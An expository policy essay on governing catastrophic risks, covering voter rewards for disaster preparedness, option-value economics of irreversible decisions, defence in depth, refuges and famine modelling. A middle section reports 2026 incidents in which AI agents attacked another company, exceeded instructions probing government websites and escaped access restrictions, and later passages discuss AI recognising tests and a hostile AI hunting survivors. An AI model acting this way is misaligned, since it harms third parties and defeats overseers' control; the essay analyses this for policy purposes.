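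The comparison with Apollo is a good reason to invest in understanding AI systems, but a regulator can restrict a product that keeps misbehaving even when the cause is unknown. The claim that dangerous systems will give no clear warning is less certain, because it depends on capabilities jumping from harmless to lethal. If capabilities grow gradually, some systems may try to evade control and fail visibly.

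Yudkowsky and Soares do not dismiss warnings altogether, and they want governments to prepare to use any that come. They point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The example suggests that after a shock, governments may adopt whatever policy is ready. So a draft AI treaty could be worth writing even if it has no chance of adoption today. Governments may also adopt a bad policy this way, so preparation has to include working out which lesson a given accident would support.

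### Whether voters reward preparation

In democracies, whether governments act on a warning depends partly on what voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied this using records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes from more than 3,000 US counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national changes between elections, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the results.

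Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's share of the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent collectively, such as on clearing debris. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, had no significant effect on the vote.

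Between 1985 and 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7.37 of damage over a single four-year election cycle. They put its full value at about $15, after allowing for interest and the gradual wearing out of things like flood defences. These figures are averages for projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra caution that additional projects might achieve less. A project worth half as much would still return several times its cost.

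Later studies in other countries partly support these results. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, examined French municipalities where mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the strain that disasters put on local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for having them. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025), another study of mayors, found that incumbents gained from a disaster only when it struck shortly before an election, with no benefit if it struck six or nine months before.

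Voters who favor disaster relief may still care about prevention. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year, to choose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they were told whether the work had succeeded, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief. Hartmann concludes that voters doubt preparedness will work.

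In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) more directly challenge the idea that voters are short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

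People's survey answers may be more public-spirited than their votes, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballots from 1990 to 2022. They found 11 general-election referendums, proposed by legislatures, that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all general-election referendums proposed by legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters may have timed some of the votes to follow a disaster, when they were more likely to win.

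These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. People learn from a ballot paper or a survey what they would be paying for, whereas in an ordinary election most voters may never hear that the president's party paid for a flood wall. Gilens and colleagues suggest that lack of publicity is part of the problem, and they cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If they are right about publicity, governments could get more credit for prevention by making it visible. That will be hardest for the largest catastrophes, because a policy that prevents extinction may never have a visible success like a flood wall holding back a river.

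### Limited disasters that changed institutions

Some warnings have produced quick and lasting changes. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled about a tenth of the early internet in less than a day. A graduate student had written it, apparently without meaning any harm. No emergency team existed to respond, and no agency was watching for such an event. The episode shocked the US Defense Department's research agency and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. Many countries now have such teams.

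The worm was close to an ideal warning. It did obvious damage without destroying the network or killing anyone, and later attacks resembled it. The response was also cheap and did not require rival powers to agree or a profitable industry to give anything up.

Governments responded less fully to Covid-19, which killed millions of people. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility alone should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. They found that such research was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect that the pandemic may have made reform harder by making the subject partisan.

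Institutions created after a warning can also disappear. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts that effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In February 2026 the New START treaty expired, although both governments still understood the danger. This left the United States and Russia without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in more than fifty years. Warnings may have to be repeated, or institutions need some way to survive after the fear that led to their creation fades.

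### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions during the summer while searching US government websites. A research model had also gained limited access to the internet that month, despite restrictions meant to prevent it. The harm seems to have been limited. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no sign of any effect on its website or databases (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

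These events resemble the feared catastrophe more closely than the bioweapon attack that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. The systems did things their developer had not asked for, without anyone misusing them. People could still stop them, so the incidents do not show how a more capable system would behave. But the incidents are hard to describe as warnings about some other problem.

OpenAI acted quickly, halting development of its models after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. By late October, The Straits Times reported, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The heads of OpenAI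 and its rival Anthropic called for the industry to slow down.

The second pause lasted only 11 days by OpenAI's count (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October. That may have been long enough for the repairs, but outsiders had little way of checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

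The American government mostly avoided new rules. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. On 29 September he and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

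The administration also sought more information. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force to coordinate policy on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is to report within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

The step with the most legal force was an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The task force is also considering whether AI companies could be held responsible for wrongdoing under existing liability laws. Both efforts rely on laws that predate the incidents.

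By December the accord had some deadlines, but nobody can fine a company that misses them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

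Both training pauses had ended by then, and the federal response had created no new legal duty for AI developers. Five months is a short time compared with the decades that nuclear treaties took, and the audits may still lead to firmer commitments. But a voluntary promise is easiest to keep while the incidents are still in the news. A year later, a developer that is losing ground to a competitor will have less reason to keep it, and voters may have forgotten why it was made.

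## Deciding when the damage and the policy may both be permanent

A government that receives an unclear warning can restrict an activity at once, or let it continue while researchers look for better evidence. Letting it continue may do permanent damage, but so may restricting it, because the country could lose an industry for good or create an authority that nobody can later remove. Economists have studied simple versions of this choice since the 1970s, mostly with dams, forests and the climate in mind.

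### Why the chance to learn favours waiting

Suppose a company wants to flood a valley to build a hydroelectric dam. Engineers can estimate the value of the electricity fairly well, but nobody knows how much people will value the valley in thirty years. A conventional analysis averages the possible values and approves the dam if the electricity is worth more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that such methods favour irreversible projects too much. So did *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), which used the example of a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. If the company leaves the valley dry, it can still build the dam after people learn what the valley is worth, but if it builds now, that knowledge will come too late to use.

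Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It arises only when the benefits are uncertain, nobody can undo the act, and better information will arrive in time to use. It holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about expected value.

A small example shows how it works. An activity yields 10 now. In the next period it yields another 10 with probability 0.8, or causes a permanent loss of 60 with probability 0.2. Once it has started, nobody can stop it. Going ahead is worth

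10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

Refusing the activity forever is worth 0, so a conventional analysis would approve it. But suppose people can wait one period and learn whether the activity is harmful. They give up the first 10, then start if it is safe and refuse if it is not. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, which is better than going ahead.

If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same odds one period later. Starting then would be worth 8 − 12, or −4, so they would refuse and get 0, which is worse than going ahead at once. Waiting can also do harm. If the activity is a new vaccine, for example, people may die for lack of it during the delay. If the delay causes a permanent loss of 3, waiting to learn is worth only 5, and going ahead at once is again better.

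### Two measures of the value of waiting

Quasi-option value is the value of what people can learn by putting off an irreversible decision. It is easy to confuse with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two. Let G be the value of going ahead now and R the value of refusing for ever. Let W<sub>L</sub> be the value of waiting if people will learn the truth before they decide, and W<sub>N</sub> the value of waiting if they can still decide later but will learn nothing. Then

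quasi-option value = W<sub>L</sub> − W<sub>N</sub>

Dixit–Pindyck value = max(G, W<sub>L</sub>) − max(G, R)

In the example, the quasi-option value is 8 − 0, or 8, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 8 − 6, or 2. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for somebody who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much better off people are when they can wait and learn than when they must choose now or never, so it is the most they should pay for the chance to wait.

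Traeger also gives the correct rule for using quasi-option value. People should go ahead now only if G − R is greater than the quasi-option value plus what he calls the "simple option value", W<sub>N</sub> − R, which is the value of being able to start later even without new information. The table applies both measures to variations on the example.

| Case | Go ahead now | Wait, then choose | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
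|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay causes a permanent loss of 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance of harm is 10% | 13 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Possible loss is 600 | −102 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay. If delay causes a loss of 3, people would learn as much by waiting as before, but the loss is too large to justify waiting. Collecting the first period's 10 is also better than waiting when the chance of harm is only 10 per cent, because the information is then worth less.

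With a possible loss of 600, a conventional analysis is enough to reject going ahead. Option theory is useful here for comparing a permanent ban with one that people can lift if the activity proves safe. Refusing for ever is worth 0, while waiting to learn is worth 8, so the ban that people can lift is better.

Writers do not always distinguish the two measures. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, ends with a formula that takes the value of waiting and subtracts the value of going ahead or of refusing for ever, whichever is higher. That gives 2 in the original example, so the formula calculates the Dixit–Pindyck value rather than quasi-option value. The chapter also reports that estimates from real cases are scarce. A study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than how analysts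 valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up a year in which to learn more reduced the value of acting at once by more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam, and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the scale of the project. When people can choose how much to do, the prospect of learning may make them less cautious. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that earlier economists exaggerated how often this happens, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which occurs when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.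 They may use more of a resource today because they expect better information to protect them from the worst outcomes later.

### What monitoring and the power to pause are worth

Waiting is worth 8 in the example only if somebody can find out whether the activity is harmful and act on the answer. If a regulator can monitor the activity but cannot hold it back, the activity starts anyway and is worth 6. If the regulator can hold it back but learns nothing, it should let the activity start, which is also worth 6. The two powers therefore add 2 when combined, and neither adds anything alone.

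Monitoring is rarely perfect. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but misses a real danger with probability m. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12m, if people start the activity after a clean result. If m is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 6.8 and is still better than going ahead at once. If m is above one in six, going ahead at once is better.

The conclusion changes when the possible loss is 600. Waiting and trusting a clean result is then worth 8 − 120m, where m is the chance of a misleading clean result. This is negative once m exceeds about 7 per cent. Going ahead without a test would be far worse, so above that level people should refuse until they have a better test. For AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them, m could be well above 7 per cent.

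A rule can also add value by postponing the point of no return. In the example, the activity becomes irreversible when it starts. If an operator could run it for one period and shut it down before any harm set in, people could collect the first 10, learn whether the activity was dangerous, and continue only if it was safe. That would be worth 10 + 8, or 18, compared with 8 for waiting. Requiring operators to keep a working shutdown method could therefore be worth far more than requiring them to wait.

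Sometimes people can learn about an activity only by doing some of it. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, quotes two economists who observed that this strengthens the case for some development. He doubts that it matters much for carbon dioxide. Even the most extreme cuts then under discussion would have lowered the concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, compared with a rise of about 120 since pre-industrial times, so emitting more would have taught scientists very little. AI developers can more plausibly claim to learn by building, but they can often study a system in a restricted setting before releasing it. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 was worth much more because its engineers looked for weaknesses instead of only waiting.

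Once the point of no return has passed, monitoring and a power to pause can no longer prevent the catastrophe, though they may still help survivors. People seldom know exactly when that point will come. If there were a 10 per cent chance of passing it each year, an agency that took seven years to set up would have about a 52 per cent chance of opening too late to prevent the catastrophe.

### When the policy also has permanent costs

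Preventing harm often means spending money that nobody can recover. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, applies option theory to such policies, using the example of a coal-burning power station that has to install scrubbers to clean its exhaust. If the pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared, the station cannot get its money back. Conventional analysis omits the value of waiting before spending it, and so favours the policy too much. When the environmental damage is also permanent, there is an opposite error, because the analysis omits the value of keeping the chance to avoid that damage. Pindyck concludes that the balance between these errors depends on how large the uncertainties are and how quickly people can resolve them.

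In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs 10, which cannot be recovered, and would prevent a permanent loss of 60 that has a 20 per cent chance of occurring. Building it now is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10, or 2, compared with doing nothing. If the government can wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and the safeguard will still work then, it has to pay only if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × (60 − 10), or 10.

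However, the government may wait too long. Let q be the probability that, if the danger is real, the point of no return will pass before anyone builds the safeguard. Waiting is worth 10 × (1 − q), and it beats acting now as long as q is below 80 per cent. The threshold falls to about 7 per cent if the possible loss is 600, and to below 1 per cent if it is 6,000. The safeguard still costs 10, so its cost matters less as the possible loss grows. For an existential catastrophe, sunk costs are a good reason to wait only if the policy is extremely expensive, the danger is very improbable, or there is clearly enough time to wait.

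Studies of climate policy in the 1990s reached conflicting results. Ha-Duong quotes Ulph and Ulph (1997), who found that for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect better information later. Kolstad (1994) also found that the irreversibility of investment had a stronger effect than the irreversibility of climate change, but he made an exception for catastrophic effects, much as the thresholds above would suggest. Peck and Teisberg found that the best policy over the next 20 to 40 years was roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved.

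In Ha-Duong's own model, governments first chose whether to cut carbon dioxide emissions sharply over two decades or leave them close to business as usual. In 2020, after learning whether climate damage would be high or low, they chose whether to stabilise the concentration at 450 or 550 parts per million. In most cases the irreversibility of climate change outweighed that of investment. The option value of early cuts was about half their opportunity cost, meaning the extra cost of cutting early instead of late. He warned that a ceiling of 450 would become unrealistic within a couple of decades if trends continued, and the concentration has since passed 420.

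The figure for a permanent loss also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. The loss of 60 in the first example could represent a loss of 1.2 a year for ever, discounted at 2 per cent. At 4 per cent, the same loss counts as 30, so going ahead is worth 12 and is better than waiting. Pindyck shows that analysts who are unsure of the rate should use one below the average of the possible rates. A benefit of $100 in a century is worth about $14 today at 2 per cent and $2 at 4 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the benefit's expected value today is about $8, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 2.6 per cent, below the average of 3 per cent.

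### Precaution and the case against regulating

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein uses option theory to propose a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In the original example, such an option would be worth buying at any price up to 2. The principle supports measures that keep a choice open, which may be much cheaper than a permanent ban.

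Option theory does not fully capture the loss of something unique. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, treats such a loss as a separate meaning of the word. People might refuse to destroy the last wild population of a species even if they had nothing more to learn about it.

Sunstein adds a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits lie in the distant future. And regulators may face uncertainty, where they do not know the probabilities, rather than risk, where they do. Without the 20 per cent figure in the example, regulators could not calculate that going ahead was worth 6.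 A cautious regulator might instead compare the worst outcomes, which are −50 for going ahead and 0 for waiting to learn.

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis reaches the opposite conclusion about AI. Much of his disagreement with Sunstein's principles concerns facts. If the danger is as remote as he believes, governments can wait and learn with little risk of acting too late. If he is right that nobody can verify a ban, then passing one does not secure the option to prevent the harm. He also fears that a ban would give rogue states an advantage. If that advantage became permanent, the ban would have its own irreversible worst case, and comparing worst cases would no longer settle the matter.

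These objections are strongest against an early and sweeping ban by one country. They are much weaker against incident reporting or inspections of large data centres, which cost little, produce information and leave governments free to change their minds. McGinnis was also writing in 2022, before OpenAI's agents attacked another company without authorisation in 2026. That attack makes it harder to be confident that governments have plenty of time.

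In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life in human rights law combined with the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They acknowledge that most experts who warn of extinction from AI do not call it highly probable, and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

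Even if a court accepted this duty, governments would still have to decide how much precaution is enough. Writing about climate change, Pindyck asks whether countries should cut emissions to their 1930 levels. Option theory gives at least part of an answer, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of learning something useful before the point of no return.

### Policies that postpone permanent decisions

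Forethought proposes several ways to put off decisions that might otherwise become permanent. One is a temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space. Another is to include reauthorisation clauses, particularly in treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings. The aim is to keep today's governments from deciding such matters for all later generations before people have had time to think about them.

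In the original example, a permanent ban on the activity is worth 0, while a one-period ban followed by an informed choice is worth 8. But the value of 8 assumes that states will make the right choice when the ban comes up for review. They may fail to agree on anything, in which case the treaty's default applies.

Suppose the ban lapses unless states renew it, and there is an even chance that they fail to renew it when the activity is dangerous. The ban is then worth 8 − 0.5 × 12, or 2. If the ban instead continues until states lift it, and there is an even chance that they fail to lift it when the activity is safe, it is worth 4. The gap grows with the possible loss. If the loss is 600, the ban that lapses is worth −52, while the ban that continues is still worth 4.

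A restriction on something that might cause an existential catastrophe should therefore usually continue until states agree to lift it. Automatic expiry is better suited to policies that would themselves be dangerous if permanent, such as emergency powers or the authoritarian government in the "Strong World Government" case. By this standard, New START had the wrong default, because its limits expired after a fixed term while the weapons remained.

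Some agreements need both kinds of default. A treaty against dangerous AI might restrict computing power and also create an international inspectorate with wide powers. States could keep the restriction in force until they voted to lift it, but require a vote every ten years to renew the inspectorate. However, the restriction would do little if nobody could check compliance, and states that wanted to escape it could vote against renewing the inspectorate. Requiring fewer votes to renew basic inspections than to renew coercive powers would reduce this danger.

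Delay often reduces an action's total benefits and can miss an important opportunity altogether, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. Waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Forethought accordingly lists making some irreversible decisions earlier as one way to improve them. For example, states might agree to share the resources of space fairly while none of them knows who will reach those resources first. Once one country has a commanding lead, it will know much more about what it would give up under such an agreement, and may refuse to sign.

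## Catastrophes that people can still survive and contain

If states fail to agree on a safeguard in time, a catastrophe may begin, but most catastrophes would have to get past further defences before they became irreversible. A virus that escapes from a laboratory has to spread around the world before it can threaten humanity, and then reach people on remote islands and in submarines. Governments can make each of these steps less likely.

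Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps humanity going if it does. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The last figure includes cases where some people survive but never recover, and die out later.

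### How the defences combine

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody releases a dangerous engineered virus this century, a 20 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction. The overall chance of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that risk to one in 2,000. Better laboratory security might reduce the first, faster detection might reduce the second, and other measures might reduce the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

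Equal cuts in percentage points lower p by different amounts. Taking 2 points off g lowers p by a tenth, off c by a fifth, and off e by two fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative reductions and ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times.

They also advise spreading a large budget over all three defences, because the most cost-effective measures in each soon run out. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on prevention halves c, but each further billion cuts it by only a tenth. Suppose also that the first billion spent on response cuts g by a third, and the first billion on resilience cuts e by a fifth. A government with $1 billion would lower p most by spending it all on prevention. With $3 billion, it could lower p to about 0.0004 by spending everything on prevention, or to about 0.00027 by spending a billion on each defence.

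A large asteroid is an exception. An impact big enough to be a catastrophe would almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. If an expensive programme cut g from 0.99 to 0.98, p would fall by only about 1 per cent. Governments should therefore spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies, rather than on reducing g.

Halving one factor halves p only if the other two stay the same. Suppose laboratory accidents cause half of all outbreaks, but only terrorists make viruses that could kill everyone. Stricter laboratory rules that prevented the accidents but did not stop the terrorists would halve c. The remaining outbreaks would be twice as dangerous on average, so p would not change.

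One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another, and the congestion kept taxiing planes from using separate routes.

### What governments can do after the first damage

Governments can probably do most against an engineered pandemic, because it grows in many small steps. If cases double every five days, a government that responds twenty days earlier faces a sixteenth as many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping response teams permanently ready and making plans that the disaster cannot disable. A virus with a long incubation period would be harder to contain, because it could spread widely before anyone noticed.

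Covid-19 provides some evidence that institutions matter at this stage. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes, reports that more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. Trust in government and low corruption also predicted better early outcomes. These are correlations, and an engineered virus could be much deadlier than Covid-19.

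A nuclear war escalates in a few very large steps, each of which may depend on orders from a handful of people. This leaves little time to respond, but stopping even one step could save millions of lives. Once soot from burning cities has filled the upper atmosphere, no government can remove it. The cold and darkness of the resulting nuclear winter would destroy harvests over several years, but governments could still ration and share food.

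An asteroid impact would leave nothing to contain, but its dust could cause a similar famine, and the same food plans would help. They would also help after a huge volcanic eruption.

Governments might be able to do the least after a catastrophe caused by a hostile AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its goals. Unlike soot or a virus, such a system could anticipate survivors' plans and hunt them down. GiveWell (2015) judged in a blog post that outright extinction was much less likely than other global catastrophes for every risk it considered, with the possible exception of advanced AI. If so, the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction may be small for most risks and large for AI, and most of the useful governance of AI has to come before the catastrophe.

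Whether people can contain an AI catastrophe depends on how capable the system is when it first does harm. An agency with the legal power to shut down data centres might contain a system like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would have much less chance against a system that had already copied itself to computers around the world.

### Whether to build refuges

Refuges are meant to lower e by keeping a small group alive when everyone else dies. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, proposes them mainly as protection against unforeseen threats. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in unpredictable ways, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause, such as lifeboats. Jebari's version is an underground refuge for about 150 people, far from any city, with a small nuclear reactor and indoor farms that could feed them for decades.

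People would have to live in the refuge all the time, because anyone who fled there after an outbreak might bring the virus in. Jebari suggests choosing most of the residents by a draft like jury service and replacing them every year or so. Even this last defence needs rules, and he considers letting the residents decide by majority vote when to open the door. As a cost comparison, he cites a $2 billion submarine with a crew of 155. A refuge ten times as expensive would still cost far less than a colony on the Moon.

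Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would often determine whether civilisation recovers. A refuge matters only if its residents survive and can help with the recovery when nobody else could. A runaway AI could probably kill them easily. In most other disasters, plenty of people outside would survive too. Nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology.

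Beckstead finds only two proposed disasters in which a refuge's residents might be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and the use of cobalt bombs. Cobalt bombs would spread long-lasting radiation, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has built one. He accepts that a refuge might also help in a famine, if it was secret enough to keep its food, or after a social collapse, if its residents were better organised than other survivors.

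The disagreement is largely about unforeseen disasters. Jebari thinks a barrier that works against many causes is valuable because nobody can list every cause. Beckstead expects unknown disasters to resemble the known ones, most of which would kill too many people or too few for a refuge to matter. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra are more hopeful, writing in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) that refuges "show much promise".

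Nobody has data that could settle this, but the three-defence model allows a comparison. If $20 billion spent on refuges cut e by 5 per cent, p would fall from 0.001 to 0.00095. A biosecurity programme that cut the chance of an outbreak by more than 5 per cent for the same money would lower p more and also prevent ordinary epidemics. Beckstead favours biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food over refuges, and he seems right on present evidence.

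A whole country or region can also serve as a refuge. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, both of which tried hard to keep Covid-19 out. A region has farms, hospitals and factories that a bunker lacks, and it needs border controls more than new buildings. But keeping the borders closed may be difficult. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to reopen.

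### Feeding people after the harvests fail

The best evidence that preparation could save lives after a global catastrophe comes from models of food supply. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled a war between Russia and the United States that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They cite an earlier estimate that such a war would cut world crop production by 89 per cent and starve 75 per cent of the world's people.

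With no international food trade and no adaptation, countries could feed an estimated 15 per cent of the world's population 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, if everyone else received nothing. The table shows how this share changes as countries add further measures.

| Measures in place | No international food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and crops for animal feed and biofuel go to people | 29% | 52% |
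| The above, plus rationing and people's needs put before animals' | 51% | 69% |
| The above, plus emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

The emergency foods include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 points with it. A technology for producing food is therefore worth more than twice as much if an agreement keeps trade going.

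Trade is also the part most likely to fail. Rivers and colleagues note that countries have restricted food exports in much smaller crises, and expect most trade to stop unless governments agree beforehand to maintain it. A government facing famine would have a strong motive to break such an agreement. Preparing emergency foods could make the agreement easier to keep, since a country that can feed its own people is more likely to export.

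Even without export bans, countries would have less food to trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models a smaller nuclear war, between India and Pakistan, that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. It assumes that each country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest. Most countries in the model still lose between 50 and 100 per cent of their imports of the main staple crops.

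Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. It leaves out deaths from the explosions, damage to infrastructure and continued fighting, and they warn in their published abstract that conflict, economic collapse or poor preparation would make the famine worse. It also leaves out frozen water pipes. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues cite a finding that a nuclear winter could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes nearly all of Europe and the United States. The figure of 109 per cent therefore means that enough food might be physically possible, but it is a poor guide to how many people would actually eat.

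A more extreme scenario is the death of every crop. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, a report written mostly in 2023, Richards (2025) asks whether the United States could survive this without foreign trade if its industry remained intact. If the crops died in September, just before the main harvests, strict rationing could make stored crops and animal products last for 21 to 22 months. If they died in December, stored crops alone would last almost 70 months.

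In that time, the country would have to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Richards estimates that they would cost about $530 billion and use about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas production. Indoor farms would be no substitute, because lighting them would take nearly seven times the electricity the country generates. The factories could probably be ready before the food ran out, but there is little room for error, and the bacteria do not provide complete nutrition. Richards therefore recommends designing and testing the factories in advance. The United States is among the countries best placed to build them, so the result does not show that others could.

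### Recovering from a collapse

Survivors also have to rebuild. GiveWell guessed that civilisation would be significantly more likely than not to recover from a global catastrophe, but called the chance of failure highly uncertain. Beckstead gives some grounds for optimism, as he expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive (at least 800,000 people today) and most disasters to leave farms, houses and mines in place.

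Survivors might not manage to rebuild an industrial society. Jebari points out that people have already used up much of the easily extracted coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution could be harder than the first. Beckstead mentions a historian's argument that advanced technology depended on a particular culture of science and industry in Europe, which survivors might not recreate.

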